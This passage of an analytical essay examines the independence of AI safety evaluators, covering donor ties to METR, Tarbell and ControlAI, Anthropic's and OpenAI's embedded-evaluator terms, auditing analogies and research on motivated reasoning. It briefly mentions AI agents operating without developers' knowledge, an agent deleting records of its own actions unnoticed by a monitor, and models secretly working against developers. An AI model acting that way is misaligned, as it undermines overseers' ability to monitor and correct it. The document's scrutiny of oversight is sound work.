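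Moskovitz's reply addresses the suspicion that he is enriching himself, but not Bass's main point, since a foundation that holds Anthropic shares can give more when Anthropic does well. Berger replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. This seems correct but has limited force, because Coefficient recommends how Good Ventures spends its money.

### Does the money reach METR?

Bass's argument is weakest for METR, whose published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The list includes the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) puts METR's share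 at about $17 million.

METR's list of funders is incomplete. It ends with "many others", gives no amounts, and includes pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, whose own donors METR does not name. Good Ventures money could reach METR through those funds. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was once an unpaid adviser to METR, according to METR's *Holden Karnofsky*. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Wikipedia's entry on *Coefficient Giving* still lists him as a board member. These are reasons to ask METR for a fuller list, but they do not establish that Good Ventures funds METR now or that METR depends on it.

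METR's rules on donations have also become stricter. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, wrote in an earlier fundraising post that METR would accept gifts from staff at AI companies, other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It says it has never taken money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. According to its conflict policy, as quoted by Protos, METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders".

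The ban matters more than it used to because those employees may soon be giving away billions. It is unclear whether it would cover an Anthropic engineer who gives to a pooled fund that then chooses METR. For now, METR can afford to turn down some donors. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that it raised $71 million in six months. Protos doubles this to get $142 million a year, which assumes that METR will repeat a successful fundraising drive. By comparison, Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an automated summary of METR's finances, gives total revenue of $13.6 million in 2025 and reports that no single source provided half of it.

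Bass's payroll remark fits the consulting firm Accenture much better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. METR appears to pass that test, at least financially, but the test does not cover evaluators whose donors own equity in the company being evaluated.

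### Do METR's findings show any sign of it?

Even if the money did reach METR, a critic would still have to find a conclusion that METR had softened, and Bass offers none. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic issued in February and said that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

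That counts against the view that METR isn't free to criticise Anthropic, but it doesn't prove independence, because an evaluator could object to details while going easy on the most important conclusion. A better test would compare METR's judgements of Anthropic with its judgements of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or with the findings of evaluators who have different donors and see the same evidence. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

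Even then, Bass's theory would be hard to test, because no finding could count against it. On his account, a reassuring report serves the network by protecting Anthropic's share price, and an alarming one serves it by advertising the power of the company's models and the need for evaluators.

He also picked a poor example. The path from Moskovitz and Tuna to Redwood Research or Epoch AI is public, including the amounts. Redwood's case is more interesting than METR's, because Redwood investigated OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, while relying on a funder whose largest donors own part of Anthropic. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that other players have in the rivalry. Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy, written before it was renamed Coefficient, required extra disclosure and review from staff who investigate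 grants. Its examples are personal ties, such as a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. A donor's shares in a company that the grantee will evaluate are a different and arguably more important kind of tie.

### Jaan Tallinn's grants

Tallinn is a better-documented link between Anthropic and METR than Moskovitz. He led Anthropic's first funding round and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him and a few others to make. METR lists the fund's recommendations among its funding sources. According to public donation records, Tallinn also gave about $4 million to the Alignment Research Center, including $1.8 million in April 2023, when METR was still part of the center. Schmidt Sciences may be a similar link. Its co-founder Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, took part in the same Anthropic funding round, though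 this does not show what he holds today.

Tallinn also pays for commentary, in amounts that can keep a small organisation going. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* records $1,535,000 from him to the group in 2025, plus $500,000 in matching funds. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development ends in catastrophe or narrowly avoids it. The same database's *General support of AI Policy Institute* lists another $1,635,000 for a body that polls Americans about AI and publishes the results.

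The link exists, but it is less clear which way it would bias anyone's judgement. Tallinn has signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A prohibition would presumably hurt Anthropic and reduce the value of his shares. A grantee trying to please him would have more reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI than to cover up for Anthropic. Tallinn has conceded that people who ask why he invests in a technology he fears have a fair point, though he rejects the suggestion that AI would not be happening without him.

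### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporting on AI, partly through fellowships that place journalists in established newsrooms. Bass lists The Verge, Science, the Los Angeles Times, The Dispatch and TIME among the outlets that have published its work. Crozier (2026) made a similar complaint in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published in the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet.

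The critics are largely right about Tarbell's funding. Protos found two awards to Tarbell, totaling $3.7 million, in Coefficient's grants database, and reports that Tarbell acknowledged Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell replies that it has a firewall, meaning that donors have no control over what its journalists report. Editors at the host newsroom, who do not work for Tarbell, must also approve a fellow's articles.

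A firewall of this kind stops a donor from blocking a story or demanding one. It doesn't affect who becomes a fellow or the decision to fund AI journalism in the first place. If Tarbell mostly chose applicants who already found AI alarming, newspapers would carry more alarming stories without any donor reading a draft. The critics have not shown that this happened. They could test for it by comparing fellows' articles with articles on the same subjects by other reporters at the same outlets.

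Tarbell's publication Transformer has covered the coming wave of donations from Anthropic's staff and warned that the money will carry a bias in the company's favour. This is some evidence that Tarbell does not protect Anthropic. Readers of a fellow's article in a general newspaper still need to know who paid for it, and most of them will not see a donor list on Tarbell's website.

### ControlAI and the two bills

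Two bills to ban superintelligence appeared within five days of each other in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American one, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British one. TIME reported that ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, had written the British bill and consulted on the American one. According to Wired, the group's American division gave input to Sanders and Casar.

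Some critics claimed at first that ControlAI had drafted both bills, which goes beyond what either magazine reported. Campaign groups and trade associations often write legislation for sympathetic politicians, who seldom have the staff to do so, and Sobel thanked ControlAI on the floor of the House of Commons for its support. But neither his press materials nor those for the American bill disclosed who had written the text, and the official page for the British bill does not mention the group.

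ControlAI's funding is harder to trace than its role in drafting laws. The Guardian and Wired both name Tallinn as a backer, but neither gives an amount, and ControlAI's website lists no funders. British law lets a company of its size file accounts without disclosing its revenue or donors. Its American arm is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely and need not publish its donors. Public documents therefore don't show whether Tallinn provides a tenth of ControlAI's budget or nearly all of it. This is poor practice for a group that helps to write national laws. Epoch AI does better, publishing every donation of $70,000 or more.

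One objection to the American bill is that its wording could benefit Tallinn as a shareholder in Anthropic. According to its summary, the bill also covers systems that someone could easily modify to gain the prohibited abilities. This would most affect developers who release their models for anyone to alter, which Anthropic does not do. Tallinn could in theory benefit if the law hurt these competitors more than it hurt Anthropic. But a simpler explanation is that the wording closes an obvious loophole, and a ban on superintelligence would be a strange way to raise the value of a company that is trying to build very powerful AI.

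### What the industry spends

AI companies and their investors directly fund both sides of the political fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. In 2026, Innovation Council Action, which supports President Trump's AI agenda, announced plans to spend at least $100 million.

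Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. This is a much clearer case of Anthropic paying for warnings about AI than anything in Bass's post, because the money came from the company itself, Anthropic announced the gift, and the recipient exists to influence elections. Anthropic presumably believes in the safeguards, but it might also gain from rules that cost smaller rivals more than they cost Anthropic, which is why its opponents accuse it of seeking regulatory capture. Its side had much less money at that point than the opposing group Leading the Future, which said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025.

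Voters expect campaign advertisements to be one-sided, and committees like Leading the Future must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Much of the other spending is less visible. Neither Public First Action nor Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, has to name its donors. Wired reported in 2026 that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and to present Chinese AI as a threat.

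Paid influencers are a more serious problem than advertisements because followers think they are hearing a friend's opinion. American rules on paid endorsements mainly concern commercial products, and the Federal Election Commission does not require influencers to disclose that someone paid them for a political post. Safety advocates also pay influencers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, runs a programme that pays video makers and other creators to cover AI risk. The programme is public, but viewers still depend on the creator to tell them that a particular video was part of it.

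### Commentators who own shares

Some commentators don't need a funder because they own stakes in AI companies. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, is among METR's critics, according to Infobae. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI while helping to set AI policy. His spokesperson denied that he had a conflict of interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay in 2024 predicting that AI would match human experts within a few years, then started an investment fund based on that view. He may well be right, but he also profits when other investors come to agree with him.

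Karnofsky's page on METR's website has a better financial disclosure than most. A short note discloses that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his marriage, though not how large that interest is.

Many of Anthropic's staff have promised their shares to charity, but this doesn't remove the conflict of interest, despite what Moskovitz's "no personal benefit" suggests. One employee who had pledged half of their equity admitted in an online discussion that the pledged money was still a source of bias. Someone who plans to spend a fortune on preventing disease or protecting animals may want it to grow more than someone who plans to spend it on themselves, and may find it easier to excuse whatever makes it grow.

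## Can an evaluator be independent of the company that gives it access?

METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates, but it cannot test an unreleased model or read an internal incident report unless the company agrees. Most outside evaluators of frontier AI need the same permission. An evaluator may also depend on a company for payment or for approval to publish, and its staff may have friends or hope to work there. A rule that deals with one of these ties usually leaves the others in place.

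### METR's ties to the companies it evaluates

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it free tokens, the units in which they charge for the use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they also subsidise its general work. If a company stopped supplying them, METR's costs would rise, though it has just raised $71 million and could presumably afford to buy its own.

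Money cannot replace access to unreleased models, and METR has been frank about what it does to keep that access. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with the companies affected the study's design and smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

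Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons does more harm. Customers and regulators would like to know which company is the most careless, and comparisons would help outsiders judge whether METR treats all companies alike. METR also let companies leave the study silently before they approved the use of their private information. If the worst of five companies had left such a study, readers would have seen a report on four and never learned that the fifth had taken part.

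METR's control over what it publishes has grown. It tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* later described this work as informal pilots that nobody should call audits. Later contracts required METR to submit some evaluation reports to the company for approval. In the 2026 pilot, the companies could withhold their own confidential information but had no right to approve the report. METR sent it to them a week before publication as a courtesy.

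The social ties are harder to assess. According to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, worked at the last two. METR's 2024 recruitment page, *Head of People*, offered catered meals in a Berkeley coworking space it shared with other AI safety organisations. METR's staff very likely have friends among the people whose work they review, and may find it awkward to embarrass them. They may also share assumptions with a company's safety staff about which dangers matter, and so miss the same things. METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. But according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR also assigns information about its funding and its relationships with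 AI companies to one of six confidentiality levels, so outsiders can't assume they see every tie.

Future employment may be the most neglected of these ties. AI companies recruit from the small group of people who know how to test frontier models, and they pay very well. Holden Karnofsky, once an adviser to METR, joined Anthropic in 2025. A young evaluator who hopes to make a similar move has a reason to avoid seeming hostile to AI companies, and METR's ban on donations from their staff doesn't remove that incentive. Nobody has shown that such hopes changed any of METR's findings, but such an effect would be very hard to detect.

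### How Anthropic's embedded evaluators work

On 12 September 2026, in an essay calling for slower AI progress, Dario Amodei made a proposal to reduce evaluators' dependence on companies for access. He asked developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's, to verify safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Several weeks of negotiation followed, and on 14 October METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any limits on access.

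Anthropic announced its terms the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it may share details when an assessment needs them. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six employees' work.

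METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR finds that a monitoring system failed to notice an agent deleting records of its own actions, it can publish that finding, but Anthropic can remove a passage that reveals, for example, how it trained the agent. METR can then say publicly that the redaction went too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what the passage contained. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories, which weakens the protection that narrow categories provide.

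METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR has similar publication rights and the same access as an employee.

No law requires Anthropic to have embedded evaluators, so it can end the arrangement with whatever notice the contract requires. METR can also leave. METR's main protection against removal is publicity, because Anthropic would have to explain its decision, which would be especially awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

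Redactions have already limited what METR could publish from a separate investigation. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The investigation began before the embedded arrangement, under different terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report, includes METR's statement that it could publish its overall conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted much of the most informative evidence. METR said the public would therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

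Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The second reason is serious if rapid progress is dangerous, but it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest. A reader who sees only the redacted report can't tell which reason justified each redaction.

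The conclusion was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. METR had also found, in a May review, that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. These are reasonable signs of independence in fact, though a finding that Anthropic's models speed up research could also appeal to investors.

### SecureBio, Accenture and OpenAI's assessors

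Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Readers of a favourable SecureBio review can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

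Accenture has a broader task. Its AI business, Faculty, will test models for dangerous behaviour and try to get past their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that Accenture is free to evaluate other developers. Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's but said the details were still being worked out. Accenture depends on Anthropic more than METR does, partly because Anthropic pays it for the evaluations and partly because a damaging report on Claude would hurt Accenture's own sales. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it.

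OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, two months after Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to its internal models and systems. The terms vary considerably. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the assessment METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

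Goodfire, the fourth, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator whose client recently tried to buy it, and might try again, would fail any ordinary test of independence in appearance.

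Apollo's rules limit what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that her team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. That rule makes it very hard for an employee to report a problem discreetly.

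None of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say the company has retreated from Altman's commitment. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had promised them access like an employee's. All three are in dispute with OpenAI, so their judgement of its motives deserves some caution, but the published terms support them on access. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

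Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the teams as well. The article discloses at the end that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. A more basic gap, which Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Checking this was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal.

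### Is METR a meaningful check?

In the essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges questions METR's staffing, authority and independence. All three doubts are reasonable even if METR's staff are entirely honest.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Employee-level access gives evaluators so many documents that some will go unreviewed. Krell says that in security audits of large organisations he has seen two auditors find real problems in the areas they had time to reach, while the rest of the audit gave unjustified assurance. METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in had a similar problem. According to Mother Jones, three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated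 much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop a release, fine a company or demand a document that the company withholds. METR's defence is partly that it never claimed such powers. It said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did not intend to provide meaningful oversight and that its priority was the science of evaluation. This was a fair answer when its tests were small pilots, but it is less satisfactory now that Anthropic presents METR's presence as a way of holding the company to account.

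METR can defend its independence by pointing to its refusal of company money, its critical reviews and its candour about the compromises in the pilot study. These are good answers to the charge that Anthropic has bought it, but Anthropic still chose METR and can choose another evaluator next year.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. In the United States, a bank can't choose its examiners or refuse to let them in. Examiners can inspect the bank's records, and their agencies can order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers. Banks pay fees to some of these agencies, but can't withhold the money if they dislike the examiners' findings. A senior examiner who leaves must usually wait a year before working for a bank she recently examined. METR has none of these powers, and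 no law makes its staff wait before they join Anthropic. METR can publish its findings, which is an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are mostly confidential.

Bank supervision also partly supports Krell's warning. In 2012 about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, according to The New York Times, but none was stationed in the investment unit that lost about $6 billion that year. Legal authority and a much larger staff didn't ensure that examiners were placed where the losses occurred.

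The rules for financial auditors are a closer comparison, because auditors are private organisations whose clients choose and pay them. American law tightened these rules in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other services. An auditor can no longer sell most consulting services to a company it audits. Independent directors, rather than managers, must hire the auditor. The partner in charge must step down after five years, and a firm generally cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit within the previous year. A public board inspects the auditors.

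Accenture would probably not count as independent, because it has a business selling Claude. METR is more independent than a financial auditor in terms of payment, since its client pays it nothing. But a company needs an audit to keep its shares listed in the United States, so an auditor that refuses to approve the accounts causes the company immediate trouble. An American developer can release a model without METR's approval, and no public board inspects METR's work.

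### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the help of the state's pollution regulator.

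The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed several things at once. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent engineers return to some of the plants to measure the same pollutants at the same place. In the second year, they began to pay auditors more if their readings agreed with these back-checks.

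The ordinary audits were highly inaccurate. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

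The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction relative to the normal variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment and back-checks would each have achieved without the other. Gujarat's auditors also had more opportunity to cheat unnoticed than METR does, since few people read their reports. It would be unfair to assume that AI evaluators falsify results at a similar rate.

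AI evaluation has a partial version of central payment. METR is funded by donations, though some of its donors own Anthropic shares. Accenture is paid by the company it evaluates. Anthropic says it would prefer government or pooled funding and has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support evaluators.

AI developers pick their own evaluators rather than having them assigned at random. Random assignment would be hard to introduce while only a handful of organisations can do the work, but a public body could at least choose among them. If METR did not know whether it would be evaluating Anthropic or Google next year, it would have less reason to please either.

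Back-checks are also rare. A second team would need the same access as the first, and outsiders can't check the work from the published report because it is heavily redacted. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face as saying that evaluators use inconsistent methods and that repeating a test may require a copy of the model. Gujarat's engineers could compare a reading with another reading and with a legal limit. There is no agreed limit for, say, a model's tendency to deceive its developers, and no American regulator would have to act if a model exceeded one.

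### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

One AI evaluation did get something like a back-check, after its creator had kept quiet about who was paying for it. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. It kept most of them private so that AI models could not learn the answers in training. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement to its paper that OpenAI had supported the project.

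In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Besides providing funding, OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. It had promised not to train its models on them, but only verbally.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that this had been a mistake. He said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch also said it was preparing a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

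There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a company that holds the answers can gain an advantage without training on them, for example by choosing whichever version of a model scores best. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 per cent of the problems. Epoch's test differed from OpenAI's in that it used a different version of the model, a changed set of problems and probably less computing power. Even so, the gap between the two scores showed why someone else needs to check a developer's own score.

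Epoch has since published the terms of OpenAI's ownership and access, in addition to its list of large donations. It also promised to tell future contributors more clearly who is funding a project and who can see their work. If it keeps that promise, a mathematician who does not want to help OpenAI can find out whether the company is involved before she writes a problem.

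## How can analysts resist loyalty to an employer or a movement?

An analyst's judgement can be biased even if nobody pays her to take a side. Epoch can publish its contracts and its donors, but readers still wouldn't know which analysts have friends at OpenAI, or which already thought AI was dangerous when they applied. Organisations tend to hire people who agree with them, and once hired, an analyst learns which opinions make colleagues take her seriously. Most of her friends may work in the same field, and her next job will probably be there too. If she writes for the public, she soon notices which messages her readers share.

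### Cultural capture

The most useful account of this kind of loyalty comes from banking. Kwak, a law professor, asks in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) why American regulators so often sided with the banks in the years before the 2008 crash. He thinks that bribes and the hope of lucrative jobs explain only part of it. Many regulators had absorbed the bankers' view of the world and sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the public. He calls this cultural capture, a kind of ideological capture in which the beliefs come from the regulated industry.

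According to Kwak, regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. He illustrates the first with a visit that staff from a new consumer protection agency made to a large bank in 2010. A bank executive mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

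Status influences people even when it has nothing to do with the subject. In one experiment Kwak cites, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz results but in fact more or less at random. Other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.

All three could affect a government official who tests a company's AI models. She may have studied with the company's researchers, earn a fraction of their pay and consider them the smartest people in her field. All three could also affect a newcomer to an AI safety group whose founder is famous for predicting catastrophe.

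Some of the psychology behind the theory is shaky. Kwak relies in part on a 1999 study in which Asian-American women did better or worse on a maths test depending on whether the researchers had first reminded them of their ethnicity or their sex. Two teams tried to repeat the study in 2014. One found no effect, and the other found one only after excluding participants who did not know the stereotypes.

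It is also very hard to show that cultural capture has happened in a particular case. Kwak (2016) concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that there is little data on whose children go to school with lobbyists' children. A regulator who worked out for herself that markets need few rules behaves just like one who picked up the idea from bankers at dinner. The theory is a good reason to have someone else check her judgement, but not to accuse her of anything.

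### Experiments on motivated reasoning

In psychology, motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence by whether one likes the conclusion it supports. The best experiments on it assign people to a side at random, so that their earlier opinions can't explain the result.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, reports an experiment in which pairs of students read the file of a lawsuit over a road accident, guessed what a judge would award, and tried to agree a settlement. They earned more for an accurate guess. When the students knew which side they were on before reading the file, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. Someone who joins an AI company or a campaign group before reading much about the risks is in the same position as the students who knew their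 side first.

Experience does not remove the effect. *Self-Persuasion* (2022), by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele, studied international debating competitions, which assign speakers to one side of a motion at random. The debaters came to believe facts that favoured their side and grew more confident in its case. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after they had heard the other side for an hour and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Company spokespeople and campaigners may be prone to the same effect, since they argue one side for years.

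Another famous result has held up less well. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one that it does not. Students rated the study they agreed with as better done, and said that reading both had strengthened their original views. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for this strengthening in three large survey experiments, including one on the death penalty, and did not find it. On average, people shifted a little in the direction of the evidence, even when they disliked it.

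The most worrying claim for a field full of mathematicians is that clever people are more swayed by their loyalties. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans the invented results of a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84 per cent of them improved, against 75 per cent with it, but the cream seems to work if one compares only 223 with 107. People who were good with numbers usually saw this. Kahan and colleagues then presented the same numbers as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. The numerate participants were much better at finding the right answer when it suited their politics, and the gap between left and right was widest among them.

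Later researchers could not confirm this last finding. In a preregistered replication published in 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues did not find that numerate people were more prone to motivated reasoning. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numeracy and motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Skill with numbers probably does not make bias worse, but neither result suggests that it offers much protection.

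People who start with different beliefs can rate the same study differently without reasoning badly, which could also explain some of these results. A doctor who hears that a new study found smoking harmless should suspect the study, because she has good reasons to think its conclusion is false. This doesn't explain the lawsuit or the debates, where chance decided who was on which side, but it matters for any argument about whether a group shares a bias or just some evidence.

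### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. She had written a paper with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several Google colleagues on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that the draft discussed the models' energy use, the racist and sexist text in their training data, the research neglected while companies pursue them, and their usefulness for spreading misinformation. Google's search engine already relied on such a model.

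Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both sides' accounts in full. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the company required two weeks to review a paper. The authors had shared this one a day before the deadline, he wrote, and submitted it without waiting. He said reviewers decided that it ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including telling her whom he had consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

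Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it within about a week. At first no one would tell her what was wrong with it. Later her manager was allowed to read comments to her from a confidential document, but not to say who had written them. She says that she never resigned. In tweets quoted by NDTV, she said Google had fired her over an email to colleagues in which she complained about this treatment. In an email, Google called parts of that message "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

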